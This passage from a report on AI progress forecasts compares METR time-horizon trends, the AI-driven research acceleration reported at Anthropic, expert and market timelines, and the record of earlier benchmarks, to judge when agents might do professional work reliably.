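His stronger argument is that they are growing more slowly. On his figures, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much less between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates put the horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October, a doubling time of about a year and a half. At that rate, agents there would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks in about 2034, compared with spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

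The later date is very uncertain because small changes in the published rates, or in the tasks that researchers delegate, would move it by years. METR's benchmark can't resolve this uncertainty because it leaves out the vague requests and unreliable tools that cause many failures at work. The growth rate on real work is therefore much less certain than the growth rate on METR's tests.

### What acceleration would change

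All these projections assume that progress continues at its recent pace, but it could speed up if AI does more of the work of developing AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report from 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models.

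Suppose the pace of both trends doubled from December 2026:

| Projection | At the recent pace | At twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on eight-hour software tasks, METR's curve | February 2028 | July 2027 |
| 99% on eight-hour software tasks, constant failure rate | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| 90% on ordinary text tasks | 2029 | Early 2028 |
| 99% on ordinary text tasks | 2036 | 2031 |

The effect is largest on the most distant date, which moves by about five years. The software projections move by only six or seven months because their assumed growth is already very fast.

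The faster dates for software may count the same speed-up twice. According to Naam, METR found that Anthropic's internal index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's November update includes models released since then, so its 3.6-month doubling time probably already reflects some of that acceleration. Software progress would have to speed up again to reach the dates in the last column. The MIT trend doesn't have this problem because it ends at about the time Anthropic's acceleration began.

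It is also uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends partly on whether AI companies can keep increasing their spending so quickly.

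Faster research may not help all kinds of work equally. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified test tasks, the kind on which models were already improving fastest. An insurer whose AI agents fail because its policy documents contradict one another might benefit much less than a software company with thorough automated tests.

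## Forecasts by people and the record of earlier benchmarks

In November 2026, people who follow AI closely gave dates from 2027 to 2040 for when AI would match or replace human experts. They disagreed mainly about how much AI will speed up its own development. Hardly any of them forecast how often an agent will do ordinary professional work correctly, so a company has to work out what each date would mean for its own work.

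### Forecasts of AI that outperforms experts

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in early 2025, forecasts some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

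Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic, from which they estimate that help from AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4%. Simple extrapolations from the new evidence suggest that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028.

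If AI did beat top experts at virtually everything, a company could probably trust agents with almost any office job that qualified staff now do. A superhuman AI researcher would matter much less to an insurer, because researchers can tolerate many failed experiments, while a wrong payment may be hard to recover. The forecast also concerns an AI company's best internal model, which may not be on sale.

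The group's forecasts have moved a lot. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group judged progress to be running at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, and moved its date for human-level AI later, to 2029–2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, has since moved his date for automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. These milestones aren't identical, but forecasts that move this much within a year are a poor basis for a multi-year contract.

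The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His main evidence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits such models even better, because laboratories can test what they mostly need to know, which is whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter. He argues that automated research would then produce systems that can do everything else.

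The forecast for law or business strategy, where results are hard to check, therefore depends on that last step. Patel doesn't think today's models could already do whole jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that they lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could keep making large gains from a fixed supply of computing power and data. Kokotajlo thinks they could, and expects that weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear fairly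 quickly.

Full automation is much harder to achieve than handling refunds reliably. Even if Erdil's date is right, agents could be doing many routine jobs unsupervised years before 2040, so the date isn't a reason for a company to wait until then.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). That leaves a 2 in 3 chance that companies will still need to plan for less capable agents.

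### Forecasts tied to named tests

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) when a model would reach 80% success on METR's software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The middle column gives the median answers from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

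| Group | 80% success | 99% success, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2029–2031 |
| Experts | 2030 | 2031–2033 |
| Public | 2037 | 2038–2040 |

An agent that fails one long task in five still needs a reviewer, so the 99% date matters more to most companies. On METR's curve, with the slope used for the earlier projections, the 99% horizon reaches eight hours nearly five doublings after the 80% horizon does. That takes about a year and a half at the most recent pace METR has measured, or two and a half years at the pace over its whole record. Forecasters who don't expect 80% until 2030 presumably expect slower progress than either pace, so the calculated 99% dates may be earlier than they would predict themselves.

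The forecasts may already be too cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, during the survey. Naam's figure for that model is about four hours, above all three medians.

AI Digest's yearly forecasting survey for 2026 covers a wider range of professional work. One of its questions also appears on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, as *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31, 2026?* The outcome will depend on the best score officially published by that date. In February, traders gave a score of 40% or more about a one-in-three chance.

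Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that by 10 November the top score was 41.3%, from Claude Fable 5.2, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%. The previous known record was 15.8%, in July. Agents did best on audio, images, reports and organising data, and often failed at programming and at projects with many files that had to fit together, such as architectural drawings. The question hasn't resolved yet, and it excludes systems that cost more than human workers, so the 41.3% may not count.

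Traders in another Manifold market bet on "the year in which the RLI automation rate first reaches or exceeds 80%". They gave 2027 a 65% chance, although there were very few of them. By a rough calculation, the score will reach 80% in about mid-2027 and 99% in about mid-2028 if the odds of success keep growing as fast as they did while the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Using the second-best model's 21.3% as the current score moves the 99% date to about mid-2029.

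Either date could be much too early. Some of the rise came from bigger budgets and other help for the agents rather than better models. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, also warns against extending the benchmark's three-month doubling to 2030. Evaluators might accept less than 99% of even a human freelancer's work when comparing it with another freelancer's.

Forecasts about business use are harder to turn into success rates. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. A company might cancel an agent that works well but costs too much. The prediction will also be difficult to check without an agreed list of projects.

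The median forecast in Metaculus's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that US employment will rise 1% by 2027, then fall 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with AI beating experts at virtually everything before 2028, unless companies are very slow to use it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI Digest's 2025 survey has resolved. More than 400 people took part, most of them with some experience in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for five benchmarks:

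| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

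The forecasters did well overall, with one large underestimate and no comparably large overestimate. They did worse on revenue, expecting a combined annualised $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the outcome was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, had a similar record. Cotra's review on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes forecasts that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

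People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. The two groups may agree on next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter for real jobs. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about when agents will be dependable at work.

Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress several times. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted that AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, years earlier than predicted. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for that year's time horizons looked too low by early March, according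 to *Hurtling through 2026*.

Even a straight extrapolation of past progress was too slow. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk published by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, extended METR's older seven-month doubling time and predicted that a model would have a 50% chance of doing a full day's work in early 2027. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, although the estimate was very uncertain.

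### How quickly earlier benchmarks filled up

ARC-AGI-3 is a striking recent example of how quickly benchmark scores can rise. It consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that an agent must explore without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles, and leading models scored less than 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

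The table's times to reach 50% on the benchmarks are upper limits, because a model may have passed that mark some months before the recorded score. The figures for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and OSWorld stop at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Launch | Time to reach 50% | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 8 months or less | 100% after 8 months (adapted setup) |
| APEX-Agents | January 2026 | 8 months or less | 82.4% after 9 months (revised tasks) |
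| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 4 months or less | 80.9% after 16 months |
| Cybench | August 2024 | 16 months or less | 82% after 16 months |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 20 months or less | 72.6% after 20 months |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | March 2026 | 4 months or less | 51.1% after 9 months |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Not reached | 41.3% after 12 months |

According to CBMM's talk, AI took until 2015 to reach human level on benchmarks released in 1998, but later benchmarks were saturated faster. Progress on some benchmarks is still slow. EnterpriseOps-Gym's best score has barely changed since July 2026, and ITBench-AA's rose by only nine percentage points in six months.

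### Why a full benchmark is weak evidence of dependability

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic impact. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than by what people can do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on a particular test.

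In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's rubrics. Fable 5.2 did better a few weeks later, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

Agents that score high on a benchmark also need to improve a lot more to become reliable. If the odds of success double at a steady pace, going from a 1% success rate to 80% takes 8.6 doublings, and going from 80% to 99% takes another 4.6. An agent that took a year to go from 1% to 80% would need more than six more months to reach 99%, even on the benchmark's own tidy tasks.

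Faulty tasks can completely hide the last stretch of improvement on a benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that errors explained why scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped near 80% in 2025, because the available estimates put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. If correct work failed all of them, a perfect agent would score about 84%. Some of the faulty tasks must have been passable, since 87% of the problems Epoch tested had been solved by at least one model. Even so, a score in the eighties could come from either a nearly perfect programmer or a mediocre one.

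### Why a slow start is weak evidence of a long wait

The same arithmetic makes early progress look slower than it is. If the odds of success double at regular intervals, a score takes slightly longer to rise from 1% to 10% than from 10% to 50%. Scores on a benchmark could therefore rise nine points in the first year and 40 in the second without the odds growing any faster.

All-or-nothing grading exaggerates this further. On legal tasks with 55 independent criteria, increasing an agent's success rate per criterion from 95% to 99% raises the share of tasks it completes from 6% to 58%. A manager who saw only the completed tasks might mistake years of falling error rates for a sudden gain in ability.

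The Remote Labor Index shows that slow early progress can be misleading. Its highest score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to only 4.17% in the first half of 2026, then reached 41.3% by November. Extending the earlier scores in a straight line would have given well under 10%. Similarly, the low scores on the DAYJOB tax test are a good reason not to let an agent handle tax returns unsupervised now, but they are poor evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2028.
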